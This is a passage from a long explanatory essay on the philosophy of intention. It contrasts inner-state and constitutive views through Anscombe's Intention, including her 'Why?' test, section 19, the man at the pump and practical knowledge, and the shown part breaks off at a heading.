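# Is intention an inner state or part of the action itself? Anscombe, Cavell and the attribution of intentions to people and AI systems

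## What are the two pictures of intention?

In the philosophy of action, "intention" names whatever distinguishes opening a window on purpose from knocking it open by accident. Some philosophers look for it in the person's mind, as a state or event that comes before the movement or goes along with it, while others look for it in the action itself. The disagreement matters most when nobody can ask the agent and trust the reply, as with a dead poet or, more recently, an AI system.

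Suppose a woman in a stuffy room gets up and opens the window. One way to describe this divides it into an inner state and a movement. First she resolves to open the window, or she wants fresh air and believes that opening the window will let it in. Then her arm moves and the window opens. On this description, her intention lies in the inner state. If a muscle spasm had moved her arm in the same way, the window would have opened without any intention. It is natural to conclude that the intention is something additional to the movement, which the spasm lacks.

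The other description has only one item, her opening the window to let in some air, so there are no separate items to join up. If someone asks why she is getting up, she answers that she is opening the window. If they ask why she is doing that, she answers that it is stuffy. Her answers describe what she is doing more fully than "her arm is moving" would. They do not report something that went on inside her a moment earlier. The spasm is a different sort of event, and it makes no sense to ask what she is doing it for. *Doing Art and Doing Other Things*, an essay on action and photography, similarly argues that when someone raises an arm because she wants a waiter's attention, we should not picture the wanting as sitting in some inner space.

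John Searle, an American philosopher of mind, worked out the two-part description in detail. McDowell (2011) explains Searle's account with the example of a woman standing on a kerb who intends to cross the street when the light turns green. When she sees the light change, that earlier intention starts to generate further ones, which Searle calls intentions in action. These are intentions to make the limb movements she needs to get across. Her limbs move and she begins to cross. For Searle, the action is a causally structured complex that includes the intentions in action.

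So Searle does make intention part of the action, but in the sense that a starter motor is part of a car. It can be described separately, and it sets the rest going. The stronger rival claim is that without the intention there would be no such event as her crossing the street, only her legs moving.

### Three uses of one word

In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) began by distinguishing three ordinary uses of the word. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) calls her book the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action, and most of the later dispute uses its terms.

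A person can have an intention for the future, as when the woman says at breakfast that she is going to open the window after lunch. She can act intentionally, as when she opens the window on purpose rather than by accidentally leaning on it. And she can do one thing with the intention of bringing about another, as when she opens the window to let a wasp out.

It is not obvious what these three uses have in common. An intention for the future can last all morning without anything happening, and if she forgets it, nothing ever will. "Intentional" seems to describe something she is doing now. The intention with which she acts concerns a result that may never come about, since the wasp may stay where it is. Yet the word is hardly ambiguous in the way "bank" is. A theory of intention therefore has to explain how the three uses are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories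 by whether they explain one use in terms of another and which use, if any, they treat as primary. It finds a deep opposition between accounts that take intention to be a mental state and use it to explain intentional action, and accounts that do not.

If we start with intentions for the future, we seem forced to treat intention as a mental state, because there is no action yet for it to belong to. On this picture, an action is intentional when such a state produces it, and the intention with which someone acts is the goal that the state represents. I think most people would come up with this theory first.

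Anscombe instead took intentional action as the central case. On her account, an action is intentional when it makes sense to ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason, rather than a cause or a piece of evidence. She returned to intentions about the future only in the last three sections of the book, where she applied the same test. "I am going to sneeze" is a prediction, since someone who asks why is asking for evidence or a cause. If the speaker says "I am going to open the window", the listener who asks why is asking for a reason, so the statement expresses an intention.

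She also argued that the uses depend on one another. If people did things but only ever answered "Why?" with "For no particular reason", the question would have no point among them, and there would be no intentional action either. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, classes this part of the book as a discussion of how intentional action depends on intentions in acting. Intention for the future remains the awkward case for her approach. A woman who means to open the window after lunch but dies at noon had an intention, but she performed no action for it to be part of.

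Anscombe had studied under Ludwig Wittgenstein and translated his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which contains the best-known statement of the puzzle. Whenever I raise my arm, it also goes up, and Wittgenstein asked what would remain of my raising it if we subtracted its going up. On the two-part description, what is left over is perhaps an act of will, or a desire together with a belief. Readers who follow Anscombe doubt that the subtraction makes sense. In *Reply to Suther and Bewes*, the literary theorist Walter Benn Michaels recalls her remark that staring at one's arm and willing it to move works no better than staring at a matchbox.

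Two things can differ without one of them containing an extra part. A genuine banknote consists only of paper and ink, and a perfect forgery has the same paper and ink but is not money. This comparison does not settle the matter in Anscombe's favour, though, because the forgery lacks the right origin, and a philosopher who thinks that intentions cause actions can say that the spasm lacks the right origin too.

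### Truman's degree

Anscombe had a practical reason for caring about intention. In 1956 the University of Oxford proposed an honorary degree for Harry Truman, the former US president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anscombe, then a fellow of Somerville College, spoke against the degree, lost, and set out her reasons in a pamphlet, *Mr Truman's Degree*. She accused Truman of murder because he had chosen to kill civilians as a means of getting Japan to surrender.

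Several possible defences of Truman depend on what he intended. One could say that he only signed an order, or that he meant to end the war and the deaths, though terrible, were not part of his aim. These defences are hard to answer if an intention is whatever the agent is thinking of when he acts, since Truman may well have been thinking of peace when he gave the order. For Anscombe, the killing was the means he chose to end the war, whatever he was thinking of.

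The lectures that became *Intention* followed in early 1957, and commentators commonly connect the two. One of the book's examples has the same structure: a man pumps water that he knows to be poisoned into a house, and says that he did not care about the poison and was only doing his job. Anscombe asks whether someone can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. Treating intentions as mental states does not commit anyone to excusing Truman. If the plan in his mind included killing civilians as a means, then he intended that killing on this view as well. But the view does need an account of intention on which a plan counts for more than a passing thought.

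### Where the labels come from

The talk of a bad and a good picture of intention came later, from arguments about art. In 1965 the American philosopher Stanley Cavell discussed modern music with the philosophers Monroe Beardsley and Joseph Margolis at a colloquium at Oberlin College. According to Barrowman's *A Plea for Intention*, their responses gave Cavell the material for a second essay, "A Matter of Meaning It" (1967). Beardsley was a natural opponent because he and the critic W. K. Wimsatt had argued in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) that a poet's intention causes the poem but does not determine what it means.

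Cavell complained that this kind of criticism rests on a "bad picture of intention". Michaels quotes the phrase in *Blind Time (Drawing with Anscombe)* (2020), citing page 227 of the 2002 edition of Cavell's *Must We Mean What We Say?* In a later edition, Cavell's essay starts on page 197 and ends before page 220. Michaels describes Cavell as following Anscombe, but Barrowman traces the essay's method to Wittgenstein and to J. L. Austin, who taught Cavell at Harvard, so Anscombe was probably one influence among several.

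"Good picture" seems to be Michaels's addition. In *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition*, an essay on two recent books about the novel, he contrasts Cavell's phrase with "Anscombe's good picture". On the bad picture, the intention is in one place, such as the author's head, and the work is in another, so a critic has to decide whether to connect them. On the good picture, no intention exists before the act or independently of it. Michaels finds the bad picture on both sides of the old quarrel in literary theory. In *Eyes Wide Shut*, he attributes it to Wimsatt and Beardsley, who wanted to keep the author's intention out of criticism, and to Alexander Nehamas, who wanted critics to interpret a text through an author they postulate.

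Anscombe appears to have used neither label. Neither occurs in the summaries of all 52 sections at the front of *Intention*, and her known descriptions of the view she opposed use other words. *I Do What Happens*, another of Michaels's essays, quotes her against philosophers who look for something that exists "purely in the sphere of the mind" and leave what a man actually does until last. She used the phrase "a mad account" for one version of the view, on which we directly know only our intention and perhaps our bodily movement, and learn the rest by watching.

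Calling one picture "good" and the other "bad" prejudges the question, and the supposedly bad picture has able defenders. *Art, Intention, and Everyday Psychology*, a reply to Michaels, describes its own understanding of intention as the more everyday one, and also as Davidsonian, after Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who did most to establish the theory that reasons cause actions. The two camps are also less neatly divided than the labels suggest. Michaels notes that until fairly recently philosophers grouped Anscombe and Davidson together under the name of the "Davidson/Anscombe thesis". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held in an early paper that the phrase "the intention with which" redescribes what the agent does and does not refer to a state or event. In that paper, the mental causes of action were desires and beliefs.

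The inner-state view is that an intention is a mental state or event distinct from the action it leads to. The constitutive view is that intention is part of what makes an event the action it is, and not a separate item behind it. People who hold the inner-state view need not suppose that we consciously announce our intentions to ourselves before we act, and people who hold the constitutive view can accept that we have thoughts, wants and plans. They disagree about whether a separate mental state or event is what makes an action intentional.

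Both views concern intention, which is easy to confuse with intentionality. In the philosophy of mind, intentionality usually means being about something, as a belief, a fear or a map is. The woman's belief that the room is stuffy has intentionality because it is about the room, but she does not intend the room to be stuffy. Her intention to open the window also has intentionality, since it is directed at opening the window. Daniel Dennett uses "intentional" in this wider sense in his term "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs, desires and intentions. Literary critics often use "intentionality" more narrowly. When Michaels writes that part of photography's attraction lies in a "refusal of intentionality", he means that the camera seems to leave out the photographer's purpose, not that the photograph isn't of anything.

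## Why does Anscombe deny that an inner item makes an action intentional?

The contrast between predicting something and expressing an intention seems at first to favour the inner-state view. In section 2 of *Intention*, Anscombe illustrated it with "I am going to be sick" and "I am going to take a walk". Both sentences have the same grammar and concern the future, yet people easily tell them apart. The obvious explanation is that the second speaker reports a state of mind, directed at the walk, which has no counterpart in the first speaker.

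### Prediction and intention (sections 2 to 4)

Anscombe thought that this explained nothing. If the second speaker is describing her present state of mind, that state must already have some features that make it an intention. But then it is hard to see why an intention has to concern the future. Nobody can intend to have taken a walk yesterday, and psychologists did not discover this by examining intentions. Defining an intention as a state of mind concerned with the future doesn't help, because the expectation of being sick is concerned with the future too. Her opponent would still have to answer the original question of how intending differs from expecting.

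Elijah Millgram (2026) points out in *The Intention of Intention* that philosophers who define mental states by their function can answer Anscombe's argument. They can say that the function of an intention is to direct action, and nobody can direct what has already happened. This is a good answer, but it gives up the idea that we recognise our intentions by looking inward, since introspection does not show us what function a state has. So Anscombe's argument damages the view that an intention is a special kind of inner experience, but does much less harm to the view that it is whatever inner state plays a certain part in producing action.

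Her own explanation, in section 3, relies on the difference between asking for evidence and asking for a reason, even when both questions use the same words. In an example from Speaks, a student says "I am going to fail this exam". Asked why, she may answer that she has failed every other exam in the class, which is evidence, or that she wants to annoy her parents, which is a reason because it explains why failing appeals to her. Speaks also considers the answer "Because I always do what I want", which sounds like evidence but supports the prediction only if she already intends to fail.

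Orders resemble expressions of intention in this respect. Anscombe imagines a doctor who tells a patient, in front of the nurse, that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre. The sentence informs the patient, gives the nurse an order, and may also express the doctor's decision. If the nurse asks why, she wants to know the point of moving the patient, not the doctor's evidence that it will happen. Few people would say that the order describes the doctor's state of mind.

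Melamed (2020), in *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention*, makes a related distinction between expressing an intention and asserting something about an action. An assertion reports what someone is doing, much as an onlooker would. A person can make such a report about herself, but she then treats her own action as if it were someone else's. Melamed also adopts the logician Peter Geach's point that saying "I intend to" does not create an intention, whereas saying "I promise to" creates a promise.

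In section 4, Anscombe wrote that any adult who saw her at her desk would know at once that she was sitting in a chair writing, and that a description like this usually tells us what the person intends as well. She took this as a reason to start with what people do and not with the contents of their minds. At most, her argument makes it reasonable to look at actions first. It is a weak argument about what intentions are because, as Speaks objects, physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but electrons do not depend on the blips.

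### The question "Why?" (sections 5 to 18)

In Section 5, Anscombe introduces her test for intentional action, the question "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. O’Brien's *Actions and questions* describes this approach as strikingly social, and it does begin with one person asking another a question.

Anscombe saw that the proposal threatens to be circular, because explaining what "reason for acting" means is the same task as explaining which sense of "Why?" is relevant. In her example, someone who has knocked a cup off a table says he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. He is giving neither evidence that the cup was going to fall nor a reason for knocking it off. His answer mentions something earlier, but that can't be what makes it state a mere cause, because a killer who explains "He killed my father" also mentions something earlier, and he is giving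 a reason.

So she collected the replies that reject the question "Why?". One is "I was not aware I was doing that" (section 6). A man sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and making a lot of sawdust. If we ask him why he is sawing Smith's plank, he may say that he had no idea it was Smith's. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, which he knows under the first description but not the second. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Oedipus, who intentionally strikes a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally strikes his father. This is why Anscombe held that actions are intentional only under a description.

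Anscombe notes in section 7 that "involuntary" is too close to "unintentional" to help explain when people can reject the question "Why?". In section 8 she therefore introduces knowledge without observation. A woman usually knows whether her knee is bent without looking or relying on a tingle. She can know in the same way that her leg jerked as she was falling asleep. But she cannot know in this way what made it jerk, so "Why?" has no application, except as a question for a physiologist. Holton, in *Anscombe II*, a lecture handout, wonders how secure this notion is. Many people count the sense of where one's limbs are as a form of perception, and it may well involve sensations.

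Anscombe discusses a harder group of cases in sections 9 to 11. A man leaps back when a crocodile lunges at him and barks. He knows without observation both that he jumped and that the crocodile made him jump. He can answer "Why did you jump?" at once, but he did not jump for a reason. Anscombe calls what he mentions a "mental cause". A mental cause can be an idea or a feeling, but it can also be something the person saw or heard. In another example, a child is terrified of a piece of red stuff on the stairs because he thinks his nurse said it was a bit of Satan, when she had presumably said "satin". He is afraid of the red stuff, but the mental cause of his fear is the nurse's remark.

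The inner-state view, at least in its simplest form, makes intentions look much like mental causes. Anscombe uses an example to separate the two. I read a message meant for a man I detest and tear it up so that he will miss an appointment. When asked why, I say that I wanted him to miss it. That need not mean that I first thought about the missed appointment, felt a desire for it and then acted on the desire. Perhaps I only thought "That unspeakable man!", tore up the message and laughed. My answer would still be true, because it gives my purpose in tearing up the message. The example counts against the view that an intention is an episode in the stream of consciousness. It leaves open whether a desire I was not thinking about caused me to act, and Speaks is right to stress that Anscombe does not say here that reasons are never causes. Davidson's later argument that they are causes is therefore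 compatible with much of what she says in these sections.

In sections 12 to 14, Anscombe explains answers like "He killed my father" by distinguishing several kinds of motive. Some, such as friendship or curiosity, put an action in a certain light. Others, such as revenge and gratitude, are backward-looking, which means that the agent mentions a past event. Backward-looking motives differ from mental causes because they involve ideas of good and harm. The avenger has to think that the killing harmed him or his family and that what he does in return harms the killer. The man who jumped back from the crocodile did not have to think that he was doing anyone good or harm.

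Holton draws attention to Anscombe's remark that reason and cause are not everywhere sharply distinct notions, which is easy to miss if one expects her always to keep them apart. If I put something down because you told me to, we could call your words either the cause of my action or my reason for it (section 15). Anscombe thought we lean towards "cause" the more the action looks like a mere response, and towards "reason" the more the agent dwells on the significance of what he was responding to.

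In section 16, Anscombe says that a positive answer to the question "Why?" can describe the past, if good or harm is involved, interpret the action, or mention something still to come. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" also accepts the question, just as someone who answers "None" accepts the question of how much money he has in his pocket. But this answer does not always make sense. If a man carefully laid out all the green books in his house on the roof and said that he was doing it for no particular reason, we would not understand him (section 18).

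Speaks thinks that this way of picking out intentional actions fails. A man who falls over because he is dizzy may know without observation both that he is falling and that dizziness is the cause, yet he does not fall intentionally. A man who deceives himself may act intentionally without knowing why. These are good counterexamples to the claim that an action is intentional whenever the agent knows without observation what he is doing and what causes it, but Anscombe did not settle on that claim. Her summary in section 16 expressly allows for involuntary movements with mental causes, and "because I'm dizzy" is not one of the answers she lists. The self-deceived man's answer is false but of the right kind. Her account is still circular, because someone who did not already have some grasp of acting for a reason could not use her list to pick out the right answers.

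### The argument of section 19

Anscombe attacks the inner-state view most directly in section 19. She claims that when we call an action intentional, we place it among the actions to which "Why?" applies, and that we do not mention any extra feature that was present when the person acted. Speaks finds the first claim close to trivial, since calling an animal canine likewise places it among the canines. Anscombe argues for the second claim with the example of a man who picks up a hammer.

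1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that his action is intentional because of an extra feature that is present when he acts. Call the feature *I*.
2. An action is intentional only under a description. So *I* has to settle the description under which this one is intentional, such as "picking up a hammer".
3. If *I* is an extra, there must be something to which we can add it, and this cannot already be an intentional action. The contraction of muscles in his arm is a plausible candidate. Anscombe's word for such movements is "preintentional".
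4. Nothing about his muscles, and nothing about the man considered by himself at that moment, settles which description *I* should contain. As far as that goes, it could be any description at all.
5. It would then be a happy accident if the *I* that occurred had anything to do with what he was actually doing.
6. Perhaps his knowledge of the contractions brings about the right *I*. But people usually know nothing about the contractions of their muscles. Perhaps he produces *I* himself, having noticed that the right result tends to follow. But then producing *I* is something he does intentionally, and it needs a second *I*.
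7. So there is no such feature.

Millgram uses the example of a cook chopping vegetables to show how odd the fifth step is. If the intention is a separate item that we can attach to any movement, it seems the cook's chopping could just as well be part of a commute or a way of joining the army.

Opponents are most likely to object to the fourth step. If "the man considered by himself" covers only his physical condition at that instant, the step is plausible, but few people would look for an intention there. Speaks suggests taking *I* to be the intention to greet someone. If a hand movement counts as waving only when this intention causes it in the right way, the connection between the intention and the description "waving" is not accidental. Anscombe could reply that a person can intend to greet someone only because there is a practice of greeting and she has learnt it, so we are no longer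 considering her by herself at one moment. An opponent can accept this, because a state of mind can exist now and owe its content to the past, just as a scar exists now but is a scar only because of an old wound.

The fifth step faces a different objection. Millgram, who is sympathetic to Anscombe, admits that it would not persuade Michael Bratman, the American philosopher who has done most to develop a theory of intentions as plans. Bratman thinks an intention is a state that guides what a person does, rather than a label stuck on a movement. It could not guide her unless it fitted her circumstances and what she had done so far, so it is no accident that the cook intends to make a salad and not to join the army. Bratman also avoids the regress in step 6, because he does not have to suppose that people deliberately summon up their intentions, any more than they summon up most of the beliefs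 that fit their surroundings.

The argument succeeds against the idea that we could start with a bare movement and turn it into an action by adding a separate item, but it does not refute every inner-state view. Holton, in *Anscombe I*, compares the relation between being coloured and being red. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can say what to add to "coloured" to get "red" without mentioning red. Holton applies the comparison to Wittgenstein's question about the raised arm. The title of *Nothing Added* (2016), an article on sections 19 and 20, sums up the claim well. The article criticizes most of the field for treating Anscombe's book as its starting point while still looking for the psychological antecedents of action.

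Anscombe also rejected the idea that "intentional" describes the manner of a movement, as "sad" describes a facial expression. A face is sad or not however we describe it, but the same action can be intentional under the description "sawing a plank" and not under "sawing Smith's plank".

### The man at the pump (sections 23 to 26)

If nothing in the man at that moment settles how to describe his action, something else must. Anscombe's example is a man pumping water into the drinking-water cistern of a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison that nobody will notice until it is too late. The house is home to party chiefs and their families, and the chiefs control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner thinks the chiefs' deaths will bring good men to power, and he has told the man at the pump all of this.

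Anscombe considers several true descriptions of a man at a pump and asks which one describes what he is doing. His arm is going up and down, its muscles are contracting, and substances are forming in his nerve fibres. The arm's shadow on a rockery looks like a face from one position, and the pump clicks out a rhythm.

Anscombe repeatedly asks "Why?" about what a man at a pump is doing. Asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he says he is working the pump. Asked why he is working the pump, he says he is replenishing the water supply. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is poisoning the people in the house. Each answer gives a reason for the action just described and is itself a description of what he is doing. If we ask why he is casting a shadow like a face, he will probably say that he did not know he was.

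In the table, a second man does the same pumping but knows nothing about the poison.

| What the man is doing | If he knows and is part of the plot | If he does not know of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Moving his arm up and down | Intentional: he is working the pump | Intentional, for the same reason |
| Working the pump | Intentional: he is replenishing the water supply | Intentional, for the same reason |
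| Replenishing the water supply | Intentional: he is poisoning the household | Intentional: it is his job, perhaps |
| Poisoning the household | Intentional: he wants better men in power | Not intentional: "I didn't know I was" |
| Casting a face-like shadow, unawares | Not intentional | Not intentional |

Only the fourth description changes from intentional to unintentional, and the reason for the third changes with it. The second man still poisons the household, because the water is just as deadly, but he does not do so intentionally.

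Anscombe labels the first four descriptions A to D. In section 26 she says that they all describe one action, and that each depends on wider circumstances than the one before. Moving an arm up and down is working a pump if the hand is on the pump handle. Working the pump is replenishing the supply if the pipes lead to the house, and that in turn is poisoning the household if there is poison in the water. This also resolves a puzzle from section 24 about when exactly the man does the poisoning. He may be miles away when his victims fall ill, but we need not look for anything further that he does then, because in these circumstances his pumping was the poisoning.

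We can speak of four intentions, or of just the one in the last description, which Anscombe says "swallows up" the earlier ones. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, notes that a person can have several such intentions without one swallowing up another. Suppose the man notices the rhythm of the clicks and keeps it going to amuse himself. He is then intentionally beating out a rhythm as well as poisoning people, but he does neither in order to do the other.

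At some point the answers stop describing what he is doing. He is pumping in order to bring good men to power, but it would be odd to say, while he stands at the pump, that he is bringing them to power, because too much could still go wrong. McGinn puts the end of the action at the point where we can express the aim only with "in order to", and Anscombe admitted that this point is not sharp. Readers place it differently. Millgram counts the change of government as the last layer of the action and leaves only the hoped-for utopia outside. The University of Notre Dame's teaching essay *Anscombe's Intention* lists saving hundreds of lives among the things he is intentionally doing.

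In section 25, Anscombe considers the man's excuse that he was only doing his job. Unlike "to get rid of them", this does not answer the question why he is poisoning the household. If we believe him, he poisons them knowingly but not intentionally. But his saying so does not make it true. The excuse has to fit the facts, for example that pumping is his usual job and that he does nothing unusual to help the poisoning. If the poisoner has hired him to pump poisoned water, he may care only about the money, but he cannot deny that he intends to pump poisoned water, because that is how he earns it. McGinn quotes Anscombe's remark that there comes a point at which only what the man himself says is a sign of his intention. That point comes only after the circumstances have ruled out much of what he might say.

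Someone who holds the inner-state view can accept nearly all of this, because the informed man and the ignorant man have different beliefs, and beliefs are states of mind. Candace Vogler, whom Millgram quotes, objects that adding *I* to an action ignores the order among the descriptions. Millgram replies that a plan in the man's head could contain the same order: move the arm to work the pump, work the pump to fill the cistern, and so on.

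Millgram's own defence of Anscombe is to treat the order as the form of the action, in Aristotle's sense. Just as a statue's shape cannot be in a different place from the bronze, the man's intention cannot be in a different place from what he is doing. States of mind may put the order into his movements, but on this account the intention is the order itself. This attractive reading of the example shows that we can say what the man intends in acting without looking behind the action, but not that there is nothing behind it.

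### What is left for inner acts (sections 27 to 31)

In section 27 Anscombe asks whether an interior act of intention ever determines what someone is doing. She does not deny that such acts occur. The man at the pump could tell himself that he is only doing his job, but we could then ask with what intention he was telling himself this. Speaks points out that someone might also recite "I hereby intend to be honest" to himself as a joke. He would then think the words without having the intention.

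Anscombe allows that a thought can sometimes affect the correct account of what someone did. If a man politely greets or embraces someone while thinking an insult, and he means the insult, we might say that the embrace was mockery. But this is possible only because an embrace is a gesture that signifies something. A contemptuous thought makes no comparable difference to whether someone is pumping water. The man must also have meant the insulting words, not just had them cross his mind, and "meaning them" brings back the notion that the inner act was supposed to explain.

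A more serious reason for believing in inner acts is that I can say what I am doing without looking, yet I seem to have to observe what actually happens (sections 28 and 29). If there are two ways of knowing, there ought to be two things known, so what I know without looking may seem to be only an act of will. Anscombe tried to answer this argument with the notion of practical knowledge, an agent's knowledge of the action under way, which she introduced in section 32.

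Anscombe argued in section 30 of *Intention* that nothing is gained by locating the real intention in whatever sets the body moving. Speaks illustrates this with skills. Someone who swims the butterfly or rides a bicycle knows what she is doing but may have no idea which muscles she uses or in what order. If what she really intended was the first contraction in the chain, she would not know her own intention. Speaks adds that Anscombe did not consider a view popular with later philosophers, that an intention is a brain state that gets its content from its relations to other brain states and to the outside world. On this view, the person need not be aware of it as a brain state. Anscombe's arguments about words in the head and contracting muscles do not count against this view. Any objection to it in *Intention* has to come from her account of how people know what they are doing.

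### A description or a theory?

The book puzzled its first readers. One reviewer, P. L. Heath, thought it had hardly got beyond a first draft. Another, Kurt Baier, admitted that he would probably have given up looking for its theme if he had not agreed to write about it. Later philosophers tended to treat it as an unfinished theory of action to complete or refute. They found three theses in it: that intentional action is more basic than the mental state of intending, that we know our own bodily movements without observation, and that a person who does one thing by doing another performs only one action.

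Rachael Wiseman, whose *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention* is the source of this history, thinks it rests on a misunderstanding. On her reading, Anscombe wanted to describe how we use the concept of intention, not to explain how states of mind are connected with bodily movements. Anscombe's model was Wittgenstein, who thought philosophers get into difficulties because they lose sight of how words work in ordinary life. Wiseman cites Anscombe's 1979 comment that her remark about one action having many descriptions "isn't a philosophical thesis at all". *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* likewise takes Anscombe's results to be accounts of our concepts in terms of our practices.

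An early reviewer worried that a description of what everybody already knows might be banal. Wiseman answers that moral philosophy needed one, because if murder is wrong whatever the consequences, we need a way to say whether what someone did was murder. When Oxford debated Truman's degree, one of his defenders said that you can't hold a man responsible just because his signature is at the foot of the order. Anscombe did not think the remark deserved an answer at the time, but Wiseman argues that over the following year she came to see that her colleagues had lost track of the question "What is he doing?". The sequence at the pump shows how to answer that question. The man's moving his arm can be his poisoning a household, and in the same way a man's signing a paper can be his killing the people of a city.

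The choice of reading affects what section 19 could prove. If Anscombe was describing a concept, then "nothing extra" is a claim about what we mean when we call an action intentional. She would have no reason to object if neuroscientists found a distinctive brain state before every intentional action. But the argument also could not refute philosophers such as Bratman, insofar as they are explaining how people manage to act and not what the word "intentional" means. If she was offering a theory of what makes actions intentional, the argument does contradict theirs, and it has the gaps described above. Speaks reads her in this second way, which is partly why he criticizes her so harshly.

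Wiseman's reading explains well why Anscombe is indifferent to mechanisms and patient with borderline cases. It accounts less well for the passages where she says how things must be. She herself describes section 19 as a proof when she summarizes it. McGinn accepts most of what Wiseman says about the method but thinks that section 20, where Anscombe argues that the three uses of "intention" depend on one another, goes beyond description. A philosopher who only wanted to describe our concept could have stopped at saying that it works this way. McGinn suspects that Anscombe went further because she believed the concept shows something essential about the human soul, its rational nature. Wittgenstein, by contrast, invited readers who think that certain concepts are the only correct ones to imagine different facts of nature.

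Speaks has a separate objection to section 20. If people only ever did things for no particular reason, perhaps nobody would have the concept of intentional action. It would not follow that nobody acted intentionally, just as people without the concept of digestion would still digest food. The objection is fair if intentional actions are a natural kind of event, like digestion. Anscombe denied this in section 47, where she said that "intentional" relates to a form of description of events.

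Even so, she was willing to ascribe intentions to animals. When a cat crouches and slinks along with its eye fixed on a bird, we say that it is stalking the bird in order to catch it. This description has the same structure as the answers of the man at the pump. McGinn adds that the cat, unlike a human agent, cannot express any knowledge of what it is doing. So "Why?" can apply to an action even if the agent cannot answer it.

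## What is practical knowledge, and how can it be part of the action?

People can usually say what they are doing without having to find out. A woman walking to the window can say "I'm going to open it" without watching her own feet. Anscombe made this ability the centre of her account. She held that no separate item behind an action makes it intentional, so she had to explain how the agent's mind is involved. She argued that the agent knows what she is doing in a special way, which Anscombe called practical knowledge.

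### From a bent knee to an open window

Anscombe started with the example of a bent knee, which a person usually knows about without observation. She used "observe" in a fairly strict sense. A person observes something if she has sensations that she can describe separately and that serve as her grounds for what she says. Someone who says there is a dog next door can separately describe the barking she heard, but she usually has no such sensation to point to when she says that her knee is bent. Li (2026) adds in *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge* that, on this definition, people can observe by touch or hearing as well as by sight.

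The example of the limbs came from Wittgenstein. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* explains that Anscombe extended the idea from limbs to intentions, which required a new account of how such knowledge can go wrong. If I think my knee is bent when it is straight, I have made an ordinary mistake about a fact, but a person who is wrong about what she is doing may have made a different sort of mistake.

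It is much harder to accept that a person can know without observation that she is opening the window. The window isn't part of her body. It may have stuck, or the catch may have come off in her hand. In section 28 Anscombe considers someone painting a wall yellow. He means to paint it yellow, but somebody may have put white paint in the tin, so how could he know without looking that the wall is turning yellow?

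One solution is to divide the knowledge in two. The painter knows without observation that he intends to paint the wall yellow, and perhaps that he is moving the brush, but he has to look to find out what colour the wall is. Li calls this the two-factor account. It assumes that two ways of knowing require two different things known, an idea Anscombe takes up in section 29.

Having two ways of knowing one thing is a problem here because the agent's knowledge of what she is doing is not supposed to depend on anyone's observation, according to *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun, 2016). In contrast, I can find out that it is raining by looking or by asking you, but your report depends on somebody's having looked. The agent's action also takes place in the room around her, and observation seems to be the only way for information about it to reach her.

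Anscombe nevertheless refused to divide a person's knowledge of her action into knowledge of her intention and knowledge of what happens. If she knows only her intention, then her action seems to stop there too, and the opening of the window becomes a "grace of fate" that follows it. Anscombe's formula was "I do what happens". She meant that when a woman opens a window, what she does and what happens to the window are one event, not that people never fail or that everything that happens is somebody's doing. Suppose someone hears a noise and asks the woman what she is doing, and she replies "Opening the window". Anscombe counts the reply as knowledge because it is true, and it is true because the movements of the woman's body are opening the window.

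This does not refute the two-factor account. Its defenders can say that success isn't a matter of luck, because intentions regularly cause what people intend, and that looking only confirms that all went well. But the formula makes Anscombe's own task harder, because she has to explain how someone can know, without looking, about the same event that an onlooker sees.

### The shopping list

In section 31 Anscombe tried comparing statements about one's own actions with orders. If I order you to fill a tank and there is a hole in the pipe, you can't carry out the order, but I have not made a false report. The man at the pump may be in a similar position when he says that he is replenishing the water supply while the water runs out through a hole round the corner. Anscombe judged this comparison inadequate, partly because it leaves out the man who says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses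 Button B. Nothing has got in his way, but he is not doing what he says.

Section 32 describes a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose that "butter" is on both lists, but the man has put margarine in his basket. The detective's record is wrong, and he should change "butter" to "margarine". It would be ridiculous for the shopper to correct his own list in the same way. He has to go back and get butter. This is true whether he or his wife wrote the list, although a list from her is more like an order and one he wrote himself expresses an intention.

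Even if the detective's list and the shopper's list contain the same words, a mismatch with the basket is an error in the detective's list but, if nothing else has gone wrong, an error in what the shopper did. Anscombe called the shopper's error a mistake in performance, as opposed to a mistake in judgment, and credited the distinction to Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil. Not every mismatch is a mistake of this sort. Schwenkler, in *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* (2015), points out that the shop may have run out of butter, or the man may have been short of money or decided that margarine would do.

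Özaltun locates the mistake by asking what I would change if I could have the day again. Suppose I say that I am going to visit a friend, then lose my way and never arrive. What I said was not true, but the next time I would say the same thing and take a map, so the mistake lies in what I did.

Schwenkler applies the same distinction to a person's thoughts, for which lists on paper are only a model. A man who wants butter picks up a packet of margarine, thinking it is butter. If he notices the mistake, he puts the packet back and looks for butter. Another man picks up the same packet out of curiosity, also thinking it is butter. When he notices the mistake, he has reason only to change his mind about what he is holding. Both men had the thought "I am picking up butter", but only the man who wanted butter was using it to control what he did.

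Philosophers often describe such cases by saying that beliefs and intentions have different directions of fit, meaning that a belief should fit the world, while the world should fit an intention. Schwenkler agrees with Kim Frost that this is not the same as Anscombe's distinction. Anyone who treats intentions as mental states can accept the idea of direction of fit. The shopping list is also limited as a model of knowledge, because it specifies what the shopper is to buy, and nobody could learn from it alone what he is buying. Anscombe therefore needed an example of someone who knows how things are in the world because he has determined how they are to be. Without one, a reader might conclude that an intention is like an order and that neither is a kind of knowledge.

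### The director and the blackboard

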